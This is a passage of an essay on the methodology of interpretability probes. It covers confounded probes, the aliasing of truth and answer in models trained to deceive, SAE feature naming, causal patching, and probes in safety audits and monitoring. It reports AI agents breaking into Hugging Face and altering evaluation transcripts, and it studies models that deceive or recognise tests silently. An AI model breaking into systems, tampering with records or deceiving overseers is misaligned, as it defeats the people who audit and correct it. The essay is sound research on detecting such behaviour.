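On the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Changing only the gender moved their scores by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Accuracy was not a reliable guide to which probes were more sensitive to gender, since the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model.

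In the original product reviews, first-person words are about equally common in negative and positive texts (66 and 68 percent), while negation words are much more common in negative ones (64 against 30 percent). Klein resampled the training data so that both were equally correlated with the target, and the probes then relied on first-person words at least as much as on negation words. The reliance on first-person words therefore came from the correlation in the probes' training data, not from a natural link between those words and sentiment. The size of the effect for negation is less certain, because replacing "not good" with "bad" can also sharpen an opinion. Two other language models judged 12 to 22 percent of the accepted negation edits to be faulty.

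### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

The most direct remedy is to train the probe on data in which the target and the nuisance variable are uncorrelated. With such data, the average shift for the best probes was within 0.08 of zero in three of the four settings. In the restaurant reviews, Qwen's probes still shifted by up to 0.28, partly because the directions for service and food opinions have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe that follows one also partly follows the other.

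A researcher who cannot change the training data can change how probes are selected. One of Klein's selection criteria is the AUROC on examples where target and nuisance disagree, shown in the last row of the noisy example. The researcher can also erase the nuisance before fitting the probe, by removing the directions along which the average activation changes with the nuisance while the target stays fixed. The table gives the resulting sensitivity for Qwen, with the change in ordinary AUROC in brackets.

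| Target and nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best where the two disagree | Same, with erased probes as candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Opinion, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Opinion, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |

The loss of accuracy is tiny compared with the gain, though a sensitivity of 0.34 to the food is still substantial. These remedies require labels for the nuisance attribute, though not edited texts, so they only protect against attributes that someone thought to label.

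The disagreement test can also miss a nuisance when the target signal is strong. Without noise, $s_2$ passes the test perfectly, because service-only reviews score 1 and food-only reviews score $\alpha$. Checking whether the score predicts the nuisance among inputs with the same target value would reveal that $s_2$ depends on it. But using that check to select probes was less reliable in Klein's experiments and raised the sensitivity to negation. Edits that change one attribute at a time remain the most direct test.

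### Perfect aliasing

Klein's training data included some examples in which target and nuisance disagreed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the case in which the two always agree in the training data, which it calls perfect aliasing.

The experiments use a simple game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In the main version, two letters newly chosen for each trial stand for 0 and 1, so the answer cannot be read from a fixed output letter.

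Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials only. In those trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training data and would be the same probe. More ally trials would not show which of the two the probe measures, because the two match in every ally trial.

The two names make opposite predictions about rival trials. Let $u$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and $v$ its score on one whose true bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

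$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(u > v) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u = v)$$

The prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the true bit, so the positive and negative trials swap places:

$$A_{\text{answer}} = P(v > u) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u = v)$$

The probabilities of $u > v$, $v > u$ and $u = v$ add up to one, so $A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{answer}} = 1$ for any network, layer or probe. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

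Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival trial in the evaluation falsely. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, over three training runs. A score this far below 0.5 means the probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse, so the activations still contained information about the true bit. A probe fitted on a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

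Reversing the sign of the ally probe would put ally trials in the wrong order, so the mixed probe is not just a reversed ally probe. It also can't be a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the truth matches the answer for allies and is its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum follows that rule. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on unseen ally trials, so its accuracy for both roles is unconfirmed.

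Aliasing leaves the probe's meaning open, and different models resolved it differently.

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | AUROC for truth, fitted on allies | AUROC for truth, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
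| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows each gave every rival the same bit regardless of the truth. They look like occasional liars because the secret bit is random, so a fixed answer is false about half the time. Reporting the rate of false answers separately for each value of the true bit would reveal this pattern.

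### Refitted and frozen probes

Aliasing also complicates comparisons between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B instructions about rivals in 15 different wordings, without changing the model's weights. One wording served as the reference. Jayabahu measured truth under the other 14 using probes refitted on ally trials from each new wording and a frozen probe that kept the direction found under the reference wording.

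On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfectly accurate on unseen ally trials. The frozen score suggests that most of the difference came from fitting a new probe. Someone with only the refitted scores might conclude instead that this wording had reversed Llama's representation of truth.

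Frozen probes can fail too. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a direction frozen from the original game scored as low as 0.282 in one Gemma model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works, while a refitted one tests whether any direction works, so reporting both lets readers separate a change in the activations from a change in the probe.

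### What the truth experiments leave open

Jayabahu's comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally probe (700 against 350). The comparison also needed labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

A more basic limit is that the secret bit appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. The version with two quantities partly addresses this. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4, and that delay is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models tested on that version deceived rivals reliably, so the main result still rests on a game with a stated bit and one-letter answers. Jayabahu does not claim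 that aliasing explains other researchers' below-chance deception probes.

### Format as a rival explanation

Datasets often accidentally confound the property being studied with another one. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. It used 250 questions of each type, with each type drawn from a different benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type with 100 percent accuracy.

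They then used regression to remove the parts of the activations that could be predicted from the question's source, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

This conclusion is too strong, because each reasoning type came from a different benchmark, which made source and type the same label. Removing everything that the source predicts leaves the three groups with practically the same average activation. When group averages are identical, the best-fitting logistic-regression probe gives the activations no weight, so its accuracy would fall to chance even if Qwen did represent reasoning types. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and they leave the milder test, removing only option count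 and length, to future work. Their result undermines the original 100 percent score as evidence about reasoning, since a probe for the source also scored 100 percent, but it doesn't rule out other evidence that Qwen represents reasoning types.

A better design varies the concept and the format separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. It presents evaluation and ordinary-use contexts in each of two formats. The probes largely tracked the benchmark format and failed to generalise when the format was moved to the other context.

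The wording of the training prompts can determine what a direction measures. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 directions for the same concept. Each was the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation minus the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. The task text stayed identical and only the surrounding wording changed. Two directions built with the same wording on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built with different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. A stability check that only resampled the tasks would have made each of these directions look almost perfectly reliable.

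The wording also determined whether the probe's score appeared to rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine wordings, even under a favourable assumption about how much the models differ.

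The usual test set for these probes has the same flaw as the reasoning data. Its evaluation examples are multiple-choice questions and its other examples are real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions from randomly flipped labels, which contain no information about evaluation. These directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the scores that an earlier study published for four models. Some of the published scores may still reflect the concept, but 0.5 is the wrong baseline for them.

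### Names taken from the strongest examples

When researchers name a category from a mixture or an SAE after the inputs that activate it most, they can't use those inputs alone to choose between the names that fit them.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration that the pattern a neuron appears to detect can depend on the text used to study it. The researchers took a neuron in BERT's final layer and found the ten sentences that most activated it in each of several collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of coats and bags. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have given the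 neuron a clear but wrong name. Across four collections, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Random directions seemed as meaningful as individual neurons. Both human annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80 percent of neurons and 82 percent of random directions, compared with 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a coherent group. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction picks out a different group in each collection.

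The illusion had exceptions. For about 2 percent of the neuron–word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction in all four collections, a far higher rate than chance would produce. Naming directions from their top examples is still common, so the check still applies to current models.

Names can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature automatically labeled "third-person singular verbs". New texts written to match the label did not activate the feature, because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tested descriptions more strictly by replacing features' activity with the activity predicted from their descriptions. Even with a statistical correction, the model did no better than with the whole component's output deleted, mainly because the predictions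 showed activity in too many places where the features were inactive.

### Choose a contrast that could break the name

To name a category is to predict which new inputs will activate it and which will not. The group of dates, for example, might really follow digits. Suppose that in a sample of 200 dates and 800 other phrases, 190 of the dates and 40 of the other phrases contain digits. A pure digit detector would then have an AUROC of 0.95 for dates, so good agreement with the date label would be weak evidence that the group represents dates. The researcher needs to test both dates and other phrases, each with and without digits.

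| | Contains digits | No digits |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "14 March 1987" | "the day after Easter" |
| Not a date | "room 1402" | "the front door" |

With equal numbers of examples in each cell, the digit detector's AUROC for dates falls to 0.5. On the two cells where date and digits disagree, it falls to 0. A true date detector would score 1 in both tests. The researcher should keep the fitted probe frozen during these tests, because refitting could produce a different category.

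In a mixture model, a component can have high responsibility for a phrase it fits poorly. The date component, for example, may have high responsibility for "room 1402" only because every other component fits even worse. Comparing the date component's density at that phrase with its density at typical dates would show whether the phrase belongs there.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied this approach to SAE features for reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45 to 90 of the 100 features, depending on the combination. These figures are somewhat high because they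 include weak effects and count the strongest result from several ways of inserting words. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 features met the stricter standard for a large effect.

For features that passed this test, a language model guessed what each one detected and tried to break the name "reasoning" in two ways:

- It wrote text without reasoning that matched the guessed pattern. This counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activity on the original reasoning texts.
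- It paraphrased reasoning text to avoid the pattern. This counted if the activity stayed below 5 percent of that maximum.

None of the 248 features passed the test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". These results are strong evidence that none of the features is active exactly when a text contains reasoning, but weaker evidence about how often the name would mislead in practice. The procedure searched for counterexamples for up to ten rounds and needed only a few to reject a feature, so a useful but imperfect detector could also fail. Running the same search on features with simpler names, such as "dates", would show how strict the test is. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of single features cannot rule out.

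They offer a reason why SAEs might capture such phrases. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a reasoning part that varies from text to text over many dimensions. With a dictionary of perpendicular unit directions and the standard sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the best code shrinks every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. Let the cue have size 0.5, and let the reasoning part have an average squared length of 1 spread over 100 dimensions, so that a typical coordinate is 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue shrinks to 0.2 and keeps a squared length of 0.04, while the reasoning part keeps about 0.0004. In squared length, the reasoning part starts four times as large as the cue and ends about a hundred times smaller. Real SAE training is more complicated, but the example shows how a sparsity penalty can favour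 a cue that accompanies a concept over the concept itself.

Most categories don't need such an elaborate search for a first test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more practical test. One language model describes a feature from one set of articles, and another uses only that description to predict the feature's activity in separate articles. The active examples come from the whole range of activity, because a description that fits the strongest examples may not fit the rest. Some inactive examples are chosen to be harder to predict correctly because a feature with a similar direction is active in them. For the date group, these might include prices and room numbers.

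Inactive or weakly active examples also help when choosing the name. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a language model predicted which images would activate a visual feature more. It was substantially more accurate when it could compare weakly activating images with the strongest ones.

If the date group includes "room 1402" but not "the day after Easter", then "phrases with digits" is a better name. That name also needs a test, such as checking whether the group includes "1987" but not "nineteen eighty-seven".

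## Test whether the network uses the structure

A probe's score is the same whether or not later layers use the information it detects. For example, "phrases with digits" could accurately describe a group of activations even if nothing later in the network depends on which phrases are in that group.

Two papers from 2021 gave early evidence that a probe can find properties a network doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT's activations and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions. To learn what a network uses, a researcher has to change its activations while it runs and see how the output changes.

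### Erasing, patching and steering

Suppose a language model continues "The key on the table" with "is" and "The keys on the table" with "are", and a probe finds a unit-length direction $w$ along which singular and plural subjects differ. Three interventions can test whether the model uses $w$ to choose the verb.

Erasure gives every input the same value along $w$, usually the average value $m$:

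$$h' = h - (w \cdot h - m)\,w$$

Patching runs the model on a base input but copies the value along $w$ from a source input:

$$h'_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} + (w \cdot h_{\text{source}} - w \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,w$$

Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha w$, whatever the input.

| Intervention | If the verb changes as predicted | If it does not change | Control |
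|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Later layers depend on something along $w$ | They ignore $w$, or find the number elsewhere too | Erase a random direction |
| Patching | Changing the value along $w$ is enough to change the verb | Changing $w$ alone is not enough | Patch from a source with the same number |
| Steering | Adding $w$ gives some control over the verb | The direction is wrong, or the push too weak | Push equally hard along a random direction |

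Patching uses values that occurred in the model, whereas a strong push can take the activation far outside its normal range, where the model's behaviour may be weak evidence of how it usually works. The controls matter because interventions can succeed for reasons unrelated to the structure being tested. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, an SAE whose directions stayed close to random did as well at causal editing as a fully trained one.

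Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful patch doesn't prove the patched part is *the* mechanism. It shows that changing this part is sufficient to shift the output on average. Changing other parts may be equally sufficient, and this one may not be necessary.

### From a toy model to a language model

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) applied most of these checks to one kind of discovered structure. The structure comes from hidden Markov models, processes that emit symbols while moving between states an observer can't see. The best possible predictor of such a process tracks the probability of each state. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. With three states, the belief states fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and a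 point's coordinates are its three probabilities. Researchers had already found such triangles in transformers trained on data from hidden Markov models, and Levinson looked for them in an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B.

Levinson first tested whether the method could recover planted structure, using a small transformer trained on five independent processes at once. The method fitted SAEs to the transformer's activations, grouped features with related directions, and fitted a triangle or similar shape to each group's contribution. Five groups matched the five processes, explaining on average 61 percent of the variation in the true belief states. For the three processes whose belief states form triangles, the figures were 89, 72 and 31 percent. These results come from the best of many combinations of settings. Choosing that combination presumably required knowing the true structure, so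 the method probably works less well on a network whose structure is unknown.

Levinson sorted the 16,384 features of a public SAE for Gemma into 512 groups and, separately, into 768. Thirteen groups looked like a shape with at least three corners. Levinson then sorted the same features at random into groups of the same sizes as a null test, and only three of those groups passed the same screening. This is reasonable evidence that related features form such shapes more often than random ones, but it doesn't show that the shapes encode probabilities. Several features could each cover a different part of a triangle without their mixture meaning anything.

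### The prediction test

If a group encodes a mixture of states, its coordinates should predict Gemma's next word better than any single feature in the group. Levinson compared the two on 50 possible next words, once for activations near the shape's corners and once for activations inside it. Of the 13 candidates, three passed near the corners and four passed inside. Two passed both tests, so five passed at least one. According to the main text and the results table, none of the three random groups passed either test, but the table's caption lists one as passing inside the shape.

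Five of the 13 real groups passed, and none of the three random groups did. Levinson calls this contrast the central result, but three random groups are too few to support a strong conclusion. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the real groups about 29 percent of the time. Two of the random groups were also much larger than any real group, with 51 and 47 features compared with at most 26.

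The $p$-values for single groups, some below $10^{-15}$, are weaker evidence than they seem because they are calculated as if the 50 words were independent, although Levinson measured them all on the same activations. The test also compares at least two free coordinates with one feature, and two numbers can easily predict better than one without forming a belief state. A fairer test would compare the coordinates with the best pair of features. Levinson acknowledges a version of this problem for the group with the strongest result, whose 26 features may combine several unrelated distinctions.

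### The one case that steering supports

Levinson then pushed activations towards one corner at a time and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The eight real groups with descriptions clear enough for this test scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358.

The highest score belonged to 768_596, a group of six features that had also passed the prediction test near the corners. Levinson describes it as the only case where prediction and steering agree, but the other four groups that passed the prediction test did not qualify for steering, so they could not have shown agreement. The top score is also weak evidence because, with eight real groups and three random ones, a real group would come first 73 percent of the time by chance. In addition, each score was the best result from several ways and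 strengths of steering.

The details of this group fit a belief state poorly. Levinson interprets its corners as third-person, first-person and second-person text, but the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text. Inside the triangle, where a mixture should matter most, the coordinates predicted worse than the best single feature. That leaves mainly a contrast between two corners, and Levinson had excluded two-cornered shapes from the search because they are no different from an ordinary linear feature.

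The names of the corners are also uncertain. Public descriptions of the features that dominate the corners mention programming terms, charitable organisations and conversational phrases, so the corners may differ in type of text rather than grammatical person. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary and says that confirming them would require data in which the values of such variables are known.

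### Causal tests of mixture models

Mixtures of factor analysers have stronger causal results. Shafran and colleagues tested them on a public benchmark. Each task specifies a variable the language model should be using, such as a place's continent or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A method must find a part of the activation that researchers can swap between inputs to change that variable. The table gives accuracy in percent.

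| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Masked neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
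| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

PCA uses the directions in which activations vary most. Masking uses labels to select individual neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labels to learn a rotation of activation space that puts the variable into a few coordinates. The mixtures beat the SAEs on all eight tasks and came close to DAS on most of the questions about places, but DAS did much better on answer position.

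Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixtures without labels but used labels to choose which components to swap. Fitting them to the benchmark's own training data probably gave the mixtures an advantage over general-purpose SAEs. Repeating the test with random components would show how much of the accuracy comes from using labels to choose them.

When the researchers could swap only the regions' centres in Gemma, accuracy on the questions about places hardly changed, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80 to 39 percent. The region an activation falls in seems to encode the continent, while the answer's position depends on where the activation lies within that region.

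Shafran and colleagues also steered text by moving activations towards a region's centre $\mu$, with $h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu$. Starting from the prompt "I think that", they tried 15 strengths and had a language model rate each continuation for fluency and for how well it matched the region's theme. The median score for steering with centres was roughly double that for SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though one of the two Llama layers was an exception. Telling the model what to write about worked better than either, and so did ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on labelled examples.

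These scores are good evidence that the centres are useful for control, but weaker evidence that the regions are natural units. The average activation of almost any set of film-related texts would probably steer the model towards films, even if the set were an arbitrary part of a larger group. Averages of random neighbourhoods of similar activations would be a better baseline for testing whether the regions are natural units.

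### Several explanations can pass the same test

A good intervention result can still leave many explanations open. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check nearly every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, then outputs 1 if both are true. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then outputs 1 if either is true.

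The researchers measured interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the output the proposed algorithm would give. Both algorithms reached 100 percent in the same network, in 159 different placements. When they instead searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, the researchers found 85, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each.

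Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by the search that started from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one. These totals overstate the variety of algorithms, because two explanations count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The totals also come from toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

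A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But "the network computes XOR with these two steps" is a claim about how the network works, and the patching results in this experiment cannot establish this claim.

### The flexible probe returns

Before patching, a researcher often transforms the activations, as DAS does with a rotation, so that the proposed variable occupies a few coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the transformation can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer gives different inputs different activations and that some activation at each layer can produce each output.

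If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible transformation can identify each input from its activation, look up what the algorithm would compute, and store the answer in the chosen coordinates. After a patch, it can convert the result into an activation that produces the required output. The network then passes the test because the transformation carries out the algorithm.

Experiments showed that such transformations can be learned. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm tracks whether the giver is the first or second name and outputs the other name. With a flexible transformation, Pythia models with random weights reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task.

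Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with flexible probes, except that here the transformation could memorise names instead of random tags. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the transformation failed on the random network but still aligned perfectly with the trained one. A rotation, which is much less flexible, also did reasonably well on the trained network with new names.

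### Linear methods can be fooled too

Restricting the transformation prevents it from acting as a lookup table, but patching a single direction can still mislead. Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen in a 2023 paper. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every normal input, but later layers would make the verb plural if it were positive and singular if it were negative. The network normally chooses its verbs without using either coordinate.

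Now patch along the diagonal between the two coordinates, from a plural source (1, 0) into a singular base (−1, 0). The formula for patching gives

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now positive, so the verb becomes plural. The diagonal appears to carry the subject's number, but the patch has only connected a signal the network doesn't use to a normally inactive coordinate that controls the verb.

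Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related case in which the patch acts through a coordinate the network normally uses. Suppose the first coordinate is the subject's gender, which has no effect on the verb, and the second is its number, which does. If "the man" is (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1), patching along the diagonal from the woman to the man gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now positive, as for a plural subject, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The result wrongly suggests that gender determines the form of the verb. They found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear transformations slightly more flexible than rotations.

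New sentences may not expose this error, because the gender and number directions probably work there too, but patching the two parts separately would expose it. Changing gender alone leaves the verb unchanged, and copying number alone does nothing because both subjects are singular. If only the combination has an effect, the direction probably joins two things that the network keeps separate. Finding the right parts to separate is harder in a real network because it requires knowing which directions later layers use.

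Wu and colleagues don't consider these illusions a serious problem. They replied to Makelov's group that the directions DAS finds remain useful for predicting and controlling a model. This is a good defence of DAS as a tool for control, but a direction can control the verb without being part of how the model normally chooses it.

### Match the claim to the evidence

Causal tests become much more informative when researchers limit the transformation in advance, test it on new inputs, and repeat the whole procedure on a random network. With these measures, tests on new names distinguished the trained Pythia model from the random one. Researchers may lose little by allowing only linear transformations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form. However, researchers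 have mostly searched with linear methods, which are likely to miss such cases.

Joshi and colleagues recommend deciding what a claim requires before choosing a method. They separate three kinds of question: whether two things are correlated, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened on one particular input if an activation had been different. Their example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request.

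| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work against new attacks |

A pilot study compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. It classified 53.5 percent of the claims as ones that could suggest more than the methods supported, or 47 percent if stock phrases such as "the circuit" did not count. Language models did most of the annotation, and the rate ranged from 34 to 66 percent when seven models repeated the annotation. The result is therefore a rough indication of how often papers use such wording, and it does not measure whether their findings are true.

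Like "represents", "encodes" has no fixed meaning. The study's coding rules place it among the strongest claims, but the checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a mere association. A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by describing the intervention and its result. For example, they can report how often patching along $w$ changed "is" to "are", how often patching along a random direction did the same, and which model and sentences they used.

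## Judge an audit that rests on a probe-defined concept

Claims about a network's internals matter more in a safety audit than in a research paper, because a developer may rely on them when deciding whether to release a model. An audit is a structured check of an AI system by its developer or outsiders, usually before release or after an incident. Many audits cover only what the model writes and does. When an audit also uses a probe, a concept such as deception in practice means whatever the probe responds to.

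### What auditors use probes for

The simplest use of a probe is as an alarm. It scores each reply for deception, and a person or another program examines the replies with high scores.

Searching for a hidden objective is harder because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, and a team that could only query the model did not. This is evidence that access helps, but not that probes do, because the successful team may have found the objective through the training data.

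*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer tool for such searches. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents did better with the tool than without it. In the audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had recognised some tests without saying so. The tool is a structure-finding probe, since nobody specifies its categories. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

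Auditors can also use single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing a finetuned model's neurons with its base model's also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

### What developers and outside assessors report

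Monitoring is continuous auditing. Developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). That works less well if a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

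Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. The team now favours safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations and investigations of incidents. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

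OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks bear on probe-defined concepts in different ways:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, one question is whether reasoning relevant to subverting oversight would be detectable.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
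- Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitors.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports and let Apollo explain how the removal affects its conclusions. A reader may therefore see a claim about a model's internals without the evidence for it, which would make Apollo's explanation important.

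Outside investigators have sometimes had very little access. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI for six days, as Goyal and colleagues note. They could not query the main model involved. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither word. The agents had also altered about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, in small ways. These alterations are a good reason to want evidence other than transcripts, but they don't show that a deception probe would have worked.

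### Deception has several definitions

Before asking how many kinds of deception a network has, an auditor needs to know what the labels count as deception. Three recent studies use definitions that can disagree:

- Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, train probes to recognise whether the prompt told the model to act deceptively.
- von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.
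- Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about a task, judged against the record of what the model saw and did.

The table applies them to three replies.

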